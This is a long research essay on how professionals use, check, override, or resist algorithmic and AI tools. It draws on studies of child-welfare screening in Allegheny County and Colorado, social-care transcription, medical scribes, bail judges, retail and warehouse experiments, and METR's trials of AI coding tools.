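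*Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2021) draws on fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. It found that people in both resented predictive software because they feared losing their skills and coming under closer surveillance by managers. A system that collects patrol data to predict crime can also show a supervisor where each officer has been. People responded with foot-dragging and by withholding or muddying the data that the system collects, which Brayne and Christin call data obfuscation.

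They conclude that predictive software moves discretion to less visible parts of the organisation, where people are less accountable for it, rather than removing it. Suppose a court requires its judges to explain every departure from the risk score. Judges may then follow the score more often, which gives more influence to the person who fills in the form and decides whether an old arrest counts. Few people will ever look at how that form was filled in, whereas a judge's reasons can be appealed. Christin wrote one of these studies and co-wrote the other, so their agreement about courts is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected teams would be.

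Staff can also give managers the opposite false impression, that a tool is more capable than it is. Lee and colleagues, for example, describe a script that condensed a university's spending log so that Copilot could answer questions about it. The script's author developed it in private, and it ran outside the university's official controls as a "shadow system". Anyone who saw only Copilot's answers would have assumed that it could handle the whole log. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such a workaround solves the immediate problem but hides the tool's limitation and makes people more dependent on the tool.

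The script can also introduce errors. If it drops some rows, Copilot may summarise the faulty file accurately, and a user who checks the answer against that file will find nothing wrong. A review might catch this, but the author had reasons to avoid one. By his account, a manager publicly questioned his job title, a senior leader demanded central approval but allowed no spending, and bureaucracy once delayed the work for months until a senior academic stepped in. Staff who have been through this are likely to keep their next script to themselves too.

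### Checking notes that a tool has drafted

AI transcription tools record a conversation and draft an official note from it, which a professional then has to stand behind. *Transcribing trust*, published in February 2026 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, examines how these tools are used in practice. It cites a claim by Keir Starmer, as prime minister, that AI tools could "almost halve" the time social workers spend on paperwork. According to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), the research covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland from spring to autumn 2025. The 39 people interviewed were mostly social workers, along with managers and technical experts. In interviews, people may describe their checking as more careful than it is when they are busy.

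Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, presented the results in the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Local authorities held social workers responsible for checking and correcting the drafts, and the social workers accepted this, but nobody had settled what a proper check involves. Some took about two minutes to read the draft for glaring errors and paste it into the council's system. Others checked it line by line against their memory of the conversation, and a few of these saved no time. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice*, writes that some social workers spent hours on checking. Two children in the same town can therefore have records of very different reliability, with nothing in either file to show it.

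Social workers mostly caught errors that clashed with what they remembered or looked wrong on the page. One draft mentioned suicidal thoughts that nobody had raised in the conversation. Others contained the wrong names, or gibberish in place of a name. Some described the weather or the family's pets when the important point was that the parents' intense arguments at home were distressing a child. One social worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it.

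None of the interviewees thought they were missing such errors in their own notes, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' notes, which suggests that not everyone's confidence is justified. The institute could not say how often errors remain in the notes, because councils mostly evaluate the tools by how much time they save.

Parker points out that a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries would be harder to notice than a plain falsehood. Each note might seem reasonable, and the pattern would appear only when someone compared many notes about men with many about women. Omissions are probably hard to catch too, since nothing on the page reminds the reader of what is missing. Spending longer checking a single note would help catch omissions but would do little to reveal bias.

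A council that judges a tool by minutes saved will rate someone who spends only two minutes reading its output as the most successful user. The savings can be real. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, told the CELCIS webinar that staff in a pilot saved up to nine hours a week. His council requires staff to edit every note and has asked first-line managers to review the records too, making sure that each one is personal to the child or family and doesn't look as though AI wrote it. This may improve the writing, but a note that sounds human can still be false, and removing the signs of AI makes it harder for later readers to know which notes need more care.

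The check matters a great deal to people who rely on social care. Jed Meers of the University of York described an experiment at the same webinar in which carers in England read one of three versions of a needs assessment. Carers whose version left out any check of the AI summary by a social worker gave lower ratings on almost every measure of fairness. Most of those whose version mentioned a check supported the tool, though they probably imagined something more thorough than a two-minute skim.

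Doctors have similar tools, called ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the note. Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, interviewed ten first-year hospital doctors in Ireland who had tried one on simulated ward rounds. The doctors immediately recognised that checking the notes would be a new task. One had noticed "axial dressing" in a note where the tool should have written Aquacel, a brand of wound dressing, and another worried about misspelt medicines and wrong doses. They also tolerated small mistakes. One said that a couple of typing errors were better than an illegible handwritten note, which is a reasonable comparison if the errors are only in the spelling.

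Some of them suggested that one doctor could check and print all the notes while the others got on with urgent work. This would save time, but checking relies on remembering what was said, and that doctor might not have been at the bedside. A doctor who was elsewhere can judge whether a note sounds right, but not whether the consultant said "two weeks" or "six weeks". The simulation could not show whether doctors would do this on a real shift, or how long they would spend checking. The University of Oxford describes evidence on the wider effects of AI scribes as scarce, and plans to observe their use in general practice and compare the scribes' notes with those that doctors write.

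### Which reasons for non-use point to a hazard

Ignored results look much alike in a usage log, but professionals ignore them for different reasons, and only some of those reasons suggest that somebody could get hurt.

Doubts about a tool's accuracy may signal a problem, especially when they follow a pattern. The breast radiologists mainly distrusted their tool's marks on scars and stable deposits. Either the tool is wrong about a recognisable kind of case or staff are discarding correct warnings, and a hospital could start to find out which by using results it already has. One breast radiologist opened a mammogram from the week before and saw that the tool had not marked the spot for which a colleague had recalled the patient. After looking at new images, she judged the spot benign. A single case proves nothing, but a few hundred, followed for long enough, would show how often the tool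 was right to leave a spot unmarked. Researchers have made similar comparisons using recorded overrides in child-welfare screening.

The clearest sign of a hazard is a lack of time to resolve disagreements between the radiologist and the tool, although the tool may not be at fault. A hospital that counts on either one to catch the other's errors has weak protection when the radiologist has under three minutes for the whole case. A more accurate model would help only by causing fewer disagreements. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes an editorial in which Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar argue for clearly separate roles for radiologists and AI. This could spare radiologists many disagreements, but it would also remove the second opinion on cases they no longer shared with AI.

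Some social workers leave a transcription tool off when they think recording could harm the person they are meeting. Several told Ada Lovelace Institute researchers that they would not record people with paranoia or schizophrenia, because being recorded would distress them. Others worried about children with bad memories of recorded police interviews. Leaving the tool off in such cases is also a sign of a hazard, which tests of transcription accuracy would not detect because the harm comes from the recording itself.

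When professionals resist a tool to protect their discretion, that alone does not show the tool is dangerous. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI on the Front Lines* describes another Duke tool, meant to identify heart-attack patients who did not need intensive care. The launch failed within three weeks. Emergency doctors objected to entering data in a separate system, and one said, "we don't need a tool to tell us how to do our job". The tool did create extra work for their department, though a different department had asked for it. The remark shows that the doctor felt entitled to decide, but not whether the tool was safe. Managers should still ask such critics for examples, since a doctor who speaks of expertise may be thinking of a particular patient. The risk grows when people defend their discretion by corrupting data, because colleagues who trust the system will then act on false information.

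Fear of blame is the hardest reason to interpret. One chest radiologist asked how anyone could trust the machine that much when "you're still responsible", so she looked closely at every case. The same worry could lead someone else to avoid the tool altogether, or to follow it so that they have an excuse if something goes wrong. Because fear of blame can lead to any of these behaviours, it is poor evidence about the tool's accuracy. It does suggest that the organisation holds people responsible for errors without giving them a way to find those errors.

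*Configuration Work* (Alcaras and Ricci, 2025) followed eight master's students with internships and other professional work, who met the researchers regularly over seven months and shared more than 600 chatbot conversations. Several described a climate of self-censorship at work, where people under-reported their chatbot use because colleagues might see it as lazy or incompetent. The researchers held the meetings away from the workplace so that the students could speak openly. Employers who ask staff the same questions at work will probably hear less, especially about uses that went wrong.

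## Records and field experiments on when overriding the tool helps

Because overrides are recorded, researchers can study thousands of them without relying on workers to admit to them. A complete record includes the tool's recommendation, the worker's decision and what happened afterwards. For example, if a tool rates a family as low risk but a social worker sends an investigator anyway, who finds a neglected child, the override was right. With enough records, researchers can work out whether overriding made decisions better or worse overall. But the records seldom show why workers overrode the tool, and professionals have many motives for ignoring one.

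### Counting errors and weighing them

Suppose a tool answers yes or no in 100 cases and gets 10 wrong. A worker overrides 15 of its answers, correcting six errors and changing nine right answers to wrong ones. Four of the tool's errors remain and she has added nine, so the total rises from 10 to 13, and a manager who counts errors would tell her to stop overriding the tool.

The errors may not be equally bad, though. Suppose the tool's errors are all missed children in danger, hers are all needless visits to safe families, and missing a child is five times as bad as a needless visit. The total harm is then 10 × 5 = 50 without overrides and 4 × 5 + 9 = 29 with them.

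If missing a child is *k* times as bad as making a needless visit, her overrides prevent harm equal to 6*k* needless visits and add 9, so they help whenever *k* is above 1.5. But high stakes alone don't justify overriding. A worker who overrode 15 cases at random would, on average, correct 1.5 errors and reverse 13.5 right answers, which is worse than leaving the tool alone even when *k* is 5.

| | Tool errors left | Right answers spoiled | Total errors | Cost at 5 to 1 |
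|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 10 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| The worker's 15 overrides | 4 | 9 | 13 | 29 |
| 15 blind overrides, on average | 8.5 | 13.5 | 22 | 56 |

The first worker does better than the blind one because 40% of the answers she overrides are wrong, compared with 10% of all answers. Good records can show what percentage of overridden answers were wrong, but they can't be used to determine *k*. A child protection agency and a family it has investigated may disagree about the value of *k*.

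### The outcome nobody sees

To do this sum for real decisions, a researcher has to know which of the 15 overrides were right, but often can see only the outcome of the option taken. If a social worker decides against an investigation, no investigator finds out whether the child was in danger. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court.

The gap can mislead. If investigators confirm a problem in most of the families whose low scores staff overrode, that is evidence that those overrides were sound. It doesn't show whether staff were right to accept other low scores, or right not to visit some high-scoring families.

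Researchers sometimes use a stand-in for the missing outcome. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, counted a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. This is a weak test, since abuse can go unreported for much longer and a neighbour may report a child who is safe. Records that cover everyone, such as hospital admissions, provide better evidence, as do experiments that randomly assign whether the tool or the person has the final say.

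### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault made the best-known study of overrides possible. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help call screeners, the staff who answer its child welfare hotline, decide whether to "screen in" a report, which means sending someone to investigate. They must screen in some reports, including those of sexual abuse, but the law lets the county dismiss reports of a more general kind (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

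De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe the first version of the tool. Its developers trained two models on reports from 2010 to 2014. One estimated the chance that a child would later be placed outside the home, and the other estimated the chance of a further report. The inputs included the family's history with child welfare, the courts and behavioural health services. The software turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the screener the highest score for any child in the household, without reasons. If a child's placement score was 18 or more, the software also labelled the case "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

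After the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros for some inputs in live use, so a parent's history could count as no history. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and found that most were the same as or very close to those the screeners had seen, but some were far off. Researchers could not ethically have shown screeners wrong scores on purpose as an experiment. After excluding calls in which screeners had no decision to make, the researchers had 11,802 reports to study.

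The researchers first checked whether the tool had influenced anyone's decisions. The overall screen-in rate stayed at around 45%, probably because the agency investigates as many families as it has staff for, but the choice of families changed. Among cases whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the screen-in rate rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it.

Screeners did not simply follow the displayed score, though. Among families shown a score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the rest. Where the correct score called for a mandatory label, they investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

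They were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all cases that carried a mandatory label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. Below the top range of scores, overestimates had no clear effect on their decisions. So the fault probably led to some needless investigations, although a family with a slightly inflated score might still have needed a visit.

In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from what the tool would have calculated with the right inputs, but a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child. Investigators' later decisions give some independent support for the study's measure. Among screened-in families with shown scores of 11 to 15, investigators accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were underestimated, compared with 15% of the others. This evidence doesn't cover families whom nobody visited.

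It is also unclear whether any screener recognised that a score was faulty. Screeners had heard the call, could look up the records that the queries had misread, and had learned the job before the tool existed. They may have judged each family themselves and given the score modest weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that screeners might have spotted the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, but that the display might equally have discouraged them from opening the original records. Good decisions on individual families did not get the database fixed, but a regular review of low-scoring families that staff had investigated anyway might have exposed the fault sooner.

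The county has now had the tool for about ten years, so many of its screeners have probably never done the job without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether such staff would catch errors as well as screeners who had worked without the tool, but their data end in December 2017, too early to tell.

### Race, and the tool since 2017

Overrides can also change how a tool affects different groups. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues studied this in Allegheny County for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). According to the summary in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), decisions based on the tool's predictions were racially biased, and workers reduced the bias by overriding wrong ones. The Associated Press reviewed research on the same tool in *racial disparity in algorithm for child neglect* and reported that it flagged a disproportionate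 number of Black children for mandatory investigation. Social workers disagreed with its scores about a third of the time.

The tool has never decided alone, so a researcher who compares workers' decisions with what the tool would have done has to choose the score that would have triggered an investigation. A narrower gap in investigation rates between Black and white children does not prove that the overrides were right, because screeners could narrow it by leaving Black children in danger or by investigating white families unnecessarily. Discretion can also widen a racial gap. In Kentucky's bail courts, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

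The findings of De-Arteaga's team about wrong scores come from a version of the tool that Allegheny County has since replaced. *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) dates the second version to December 2018. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) lists changes to the outcomes the tool predicts, its inputs, the modelling method and the policy around it.

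Meanwhile, opposition to the tool grew. WESA (2023), a Pittsburgh radio station, carried a report that several civil rights complaints had reached the authorities the previous autumn. ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* describes one complaint, which alleged unlawful disability discrimination, and says that the US Justice Department considered a formal investigation. The county still defends the tool, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as in use.

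### A trial with hospital records

A randomized trial in Colorado comes closer to measuring what happens to the children. The trial, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), took place in a large county where teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, it randomly assigned families to have a tool's score either shown to the team or hidden, and a family stayed in the same group if it was reported again. The trial covered 4,681 children and took their outcomes from statewide hospital records, which were available whether or not anyone had investigated the family.

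The score again ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal to foster care within two years. It drew mainly on the family's past contact with child protection. It did not use the new allegation, because the state's servers did not hold the text of incoming reports. Workers knew this, and their training included cases where the score should not decide whether to investigate. For example, a child with no history gets a low score, but a clear allegation of sexual abuse requires an investigation.

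Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. Children whose families had a visible score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury. They also did better by 0.05 standard deviations on an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, a small and barely statistically significant difference. The county did not investigate more families overall, or more of those with high scores. Workers sent more investigators to children who later proved to be at risk and fewer to children in better health.

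Judging from the discussion notes, teams talked more about family structure and changes in the family's circumstances when they had the score. Grimon and Mills believe that the score saved them from having to piece together the past and left them freer to consider the present allegation. The gains were concentrated in more complex reports, including those where workers had expressed uncertainty.

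The trial tested the effect of giving workers a score they could disregard. No group had decisions made by the score alone, because that was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills estimate by other means that workers with the tool would probably have done better than the tool alone, but that comparison rests on more assumptions than the trial. Hospital visits also miss neglect that never brings a child to hospital, but they are a much better guide than repeat calls to the hotline.

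### Merchants, packers and vending machines

Companies can run bolder experiments because a bad decision loses money rather than endangering a child. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a car parts retailer whose software recommended removing certain products from its stores. Merchants, who manage the product range, could override the software and keep them. The experiment covered 4,397 products and 2,815 stores. For each product, the retailer followed the software in a randomly chosen 15% of stores and the merchant's decision in the rest, so the researchers could compare the profit from keeping the product with the profit from removing it.

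The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, but merchants did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing and worse on mature or declining ones. Software has little sales history to learn from when a part is new, while a merchant may have heard from garages that they are starting to need it. For an old part, the software has years of figures, and the merchant's extra knowledge may be little more than attachment to a product that used to sell.

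A later experiment at a chain of car-parts stores had the opposite overall result. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) studied 24 merchants and 17,476 products. Merchants could change only the sales forecast that went into the inventory algorithm. Profit was 4.92% higher on average than under full automation. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, a survey of research in the journal *Management Science*, notes that the benefit was greatest for products with high margins, short histories or large suppliers.

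In both experiments, people contributed most where data were scarce. The experiments can't establish that people should correct a tool's inputs and leave its outputs alone, because they also differed in the decision being made and the range of products.

Warehouse packers at the Chinese company Alibaba receive software instructions on which items to put in which box, and in what order, to fill the box tightly. Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, found that packers deviated from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by taking a larger box, and that the deviations lengthened packing time.

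Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons packers depart from the software's instructions. Sometimes the packer has information the software lacks and finds a better solution. For example, a packer might see that a toy's odd shape won't fit in its assigned spot. In other cases, the packer can't or won't follow a complicated instruction exactly, because it is hard to reproduce the arrangement on the screen with seven objects to fit and a queue of orders waiting.

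The researchers built a model to predict which packages packers would move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance instead of forbidding the switch. They then assigned orders at random to the old or the new software. Packers switched boxes for 23.8% of the targeted packages under the new software, compared with 29.5% under the old, and average packing time for these packages was 4.5% lower. The new instructions were closer to work-as-done than the old ones, which were based on the assumption that packers could do whatever was geometrically possible.

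*A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that limited overrides instead, at a Chinese company that runs more than 59,000 vending machines. The researchers randomly assigned 553 workers to one of three rules for changing the stock levels set by an algorithm. Some could make no changes, some could make any change, and the rest could only lower the quantity of at most two products per machine.

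Compared with no overrides, free overriding cut inventory by 1.95% but cut sales by 1.19%. Under the two-product limit, inventory fell by 1.28% and sales did not fall. Workers chose better products to override when they could override only a few. The gains were largest for experienced workers and for products with growing sales, where the car-parts merchants had also done well.

A limit like this is easy to impose and suits vending machines, where a bad choice means an empty slot. In child protection it would be reckless, because a screener who had used up her overrides by noon would have to accept a low score for the next family even if she had just heard a child screaming over the phone.

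### Information, feedback and time

Many researchers doubt that people can oversee algorithms at all. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that the vast majority of the evidence suggests they cannot, and that rules requiring human oversight create a false sense of security. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

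In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American bail judges, using statistical methods they developed to account for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to salient events.

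*Man and machine* (2026) explores the difference between the successful judges and the others using further details from case reports, such as whether the defendant was homeless and what a pretrial officer had recommended. A model trained with these details became better at predicting the decisions of the successful judges and worse at predicting those of the others. But the study covered only 62 judges, so the successful group had about six.

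The evidence that overriding helps is strongest when people have information the tool lacks. This fits the screeners who could read the original records, the Colorado teams who knew the new allegation, and the merchants who did well with new products. People also have to know when their information matters. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises work by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that people tend to mix their own forecast with the tool's in fixed proportions. If a tool predicts sales of 100 and a shopkeeper who always splits the difference expects 140, she orders 120. She should order more than that if she knows about a festival next door, and less if she only has a hunch. Telling people which inputs the tool uses reduced the problem, because they could see whether it already used their information.

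Seeing the tool's reasons may also help. In a field experiment on loan decisions by Wang and colleagues, people and an algorithm working together did better than either alone. One of the researchers told ASU News, in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), that evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons were better at choosing when to disagree with it, though they did not disagree much more often. They could spot cases where the factors the algorithm highlighted were inconsistent with one another.

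Feedback plausibly helps people learn when to override a tool, but none of these field experiments tested this directly. Someone who never learns which overrides were mistakes has little chance of improving. A judge may well hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but he can't find out which jailed defendants would have stayed out of trouble, so what he does learn pushes him toward caution. The vending workers' results are at least consistent with learning, since the experienced workers chose best. In an online experiment with 754 managers, also described in the *Management Science* survey, feedback on their own hiring performance raised the share who delegated to an algorithm from 34% to 50%. This shows that feedback can curb overconfidence, but not whether the managers who still relied on themselves were right to do so.

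There is even less direct evidence that time matters, because none of these studies varied it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that screeners had time to inspect the raw data. The Colorado teams had only minutes for each family, but one person looked things up while another took notes. A screener working alone at the same pace would have the same right to override and the same access to the records, but much less time to read them.

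## Randomized trials of programmers' felt and measured speed-ups

Programmers have much more freedom in how they use AI tools than hotline screeners or warehouse packers do. They keep some of the code a tool suggests, rewrite some and delete the rest, and usually nobody records which suggestions they reject. Managers therefore have few overrides to count, and most of them want to know whether the tool saves time. In early 2025, researchers found that experienced programmers who thought AI had made them faster were taking longer. When the same researchers tried to repeat the study with newer tools, some programmers would no longer work without AI, even for pay.

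### Earlier trials that found gains

Most earlier experiments had found that AI helped. Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a basic web server, and those who had GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as they type, finished 56% faster. Paradis and colleagues found a 21% speed-up at Google. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) describes their trial as timing 96 full-time engineers on a complex task of the kind large companies have. Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that those with AI completed 26% more tasks, and that less experienced developers gained more.

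In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) see two problems with this evidence. First, a basic web server is a standard exercise, and the model's training data probably included many examples, so the result may not carry over to ordinary work. Second, the field experiments used real work but measured output by counting things such as lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). Developers with AI may write longer code that does the same job, or split one change into three pull requests, which raises the count even though they have done no more work.

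*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out that these studies tested first-generation assistants, which complete code or answer questions. An agent, by contrast, can carry out a whole task, editing files and running commands.

### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker and Rush's team at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates the capabilities of advanced AI models, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the projects were about ten years old and contained 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

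Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether to allow AI for each task. When it was allowed, the developer could use any AI tool or none. Otherwise, generative AI was off limits. The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. They used the agent in 55% of the tasks that allowed AI.

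Because the researchers randomized tasks rather than people, every developer worked under both conditions, and differences in skill between people can't explain the result. The developers also listed their tasks before the randomization, so nobody could make AI look productive by splitting one task into three. A developer could still do a task more elaborately with AI, but those who said they had done so showed a smaller slowdown than the others.

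The researchers measured the effect of AI as

S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI disallowed] − 1

where E stands for the expected, or average, time. If S is −0.5, tasks take half as long with AI allowed, and if S is 0, AI makes no difference. The trial's estimate was 0.19, so tasks took 19% longer. METR (2026) gives the confidence interval as +2% to +39%. The lower end is close to no effect, and one of the other methods the researchers tried, which treats the 16 developers as a sample of a larger group, makes the interval somewhat wider.

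Almost everyone had expected the opposite. Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning expected still larger savings. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, these percentages work out as follows:

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
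| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers timed their own work, including any changes a reviewer asked for. The researchers checked many of these self-reported times, which could have been inaccurate, against screen recordings. For those tasks, the slowdown was 25% according to the recordings and 24% according to the developers' own figures.

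### Why the raw ratio was 34%

Dividing the average time with AI by the average time without it gives a slowdown of 34%, rather than the published 19%. The coin toss happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, which makes AI look worse than it was. Before the toss, developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. A gap of this size can easily arise by chance.

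To correct for it, the researchers fitted the equation

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + error

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The term with F absorbs differences in difficulty, leaving β to capture the effect of AI, and S equals e^β − 1. A rough check gives a similar answer. The AI tasks were about 9% harder, and 1.34 divided by 1.09 is about 1.23. The remaining difference from 1.19 may come from the logarithms, which give a few very long tasks less weight than a plain average does.

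### Where the time went

The researchers watched 143 hours of screen recordings, just under a third of all the working time, and labelled the developers' activity at intervals of about ten seconds. They then excluded faulty recordings, such as those whose length did not match the reported time, and analysed the remaining 84 hours.

With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. Instead, they wrote prompts, waited for the tool (about 4% of their time) and reviewed and cleaned up its output (about 9%). They also spent somewhat more time idle, with nothing happening on the screen. One developer said he went on Twitter while he waited, so some of the idle time may also have been spent waiting for the tool.

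If these shares held for the 119-minute task above, reviewing and cleaning would take about 11 minutes and waiting about 5. Those 16 minutes are fewer than the 19 that AI added, and the developer also spent less of her time writing code. Checking therefore took substantial time but can't explain the whole slowdown. Prompting and idling probably account for much of the rest.

Most of this checking was informal. All the developers said they had to modify the tool's code, and three-quarters said they read every line of it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then reversed all the changes and did the job by hand, so the project's history would show only his final code.

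### Five likely causes

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and judged five likely. One was that the tool was unreliable, as shown by how much of its code the developers rejected. Another was that the projects were large and complex. Developers said the tool did worse in such projects and sometimes changed unrelated parts of a file.

The developers also relied on unwritten knowledge. One explained that a certain line had to stay because of an odd case of compatibility with older versions, information the model had no access to. They also knew their own projects so well that AI could add little, and the slowdown was greater on types of task in which they rated themselves highly experienced. But one developer thought AI had saved him three hours when he first used a feature of Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code.

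The fifth cause was over-optimism. The developers didn't have to use AI, so anyone who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped. They kept using it in most of the tasks where it was allowed, apparently because they thought it was helping.

These explanations are tentative because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably. In the original data, for example, only one developer had more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor, and that developer worked about 25% faster with AI. This suggested that the others needed more practice. A second developer then reported a mistake in the survey answers and turned out to have had more than 100 hours' experience before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, and including their tasks reduced the apparent gain among experienced users to roughly zero.

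The researchers warn against applying the result to most programmers, other occupations or later models. They think AI may well have sped up work on small new projects even at the time of the study. METR (2025) said it was concerned that readers would take the slowdown to mean AI tools were not useful, even though it had recently published research showing that AI could complete tasks that take people an hour or two.

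The trial might have given a very different result in another setting, even with the same tools. An outside reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, assumes that the effect of AI varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, the next trial could plausibly find that tasks take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more with AI, and the probability that it would also find a slowdown is 66% to 79%.

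### One participant's account

One of the 16 programmers is the only active maintainer of a program that imitates much of a web browser. He completed 19 tasks on weekends in March and April 2025, nine of them with AI allowed. His main complaint was that the agent did not match the style of the existing code. When he used it to write large numbers of similar tests, its output did not follow the examples in neighbouring folders and was full of needless comments. He kept checking the tests and rewriting his instructions until he got three or four good ones in a row. Then the output would go wrong in some bizarre way, and he would start a new session with the same instructions.

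He also expected AI to be good at turning official web standards into code, because the standards are written almost like code. But one model kept adding a constant that isn't in the current standard, apparently because older parts of the standard had similar constants.

He had more fun getting the agent through repetitive work than doing it himself, and treated it as a kind of game. He was not very surprised that working with the agent had felt faster than it was. On the tasks without AI, he had just written code for a project he knew well. He doubted that more practice with the agent would have made much difference. He wrote this after the results came out, so hindsight may have made the pattern clearer to him than it was at the time.

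### Why slower work felt faster

The developers were fairly good at forecasting which tasks would take longer, both with AI and without it. They also had some sense of where AI would help. On the tasks where they expected to save a third of their time or more, AI did not slow them down, and the less they expected to save, the greater the slowdown. But they overestimated the saving on all the tasks.

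Experience does little to correct this kind of mistake, because a developer who spends two hours fixing a bug with AI never finds out how long the fix would have taken without AI. She has to guess, and she may guess too high if the work is tedious.

Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, though another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. People may reasonably accept a longer job if it is more pleasant. They may also mistake ease for speed, but the trial did not test this. In an IBM article, *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Davison asked Nate Rush about the gap. Rush replied that his team's work "does not fully speak to" it, and added that time is only one aspect of productivity.

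Employers often rely on this kind of estimate. When a council asks social workers how many hours a transcription tool has saved them, the social workers must compare the week they had with one they can only imagine. Their answers may be right, but the METR trial shows that sincere people who are experienced with a tool can be wrong even about whether it saves time. METR is sceptical of the size of the gains that technical workers reported in its 2026 survey.

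### The second trial

The 19% slowdown is now dated, because developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025 and the models have improved a great deal since. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial.

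| | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The minus signs mean that tasks took less time with AI. Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. Some posts online announced that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, set out to correct that misreading. The 18% figure comes from ten people, and METR did not present it as a reliable estimate even for them.

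Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that the main problem was who took part. More developers than before declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some from joining.

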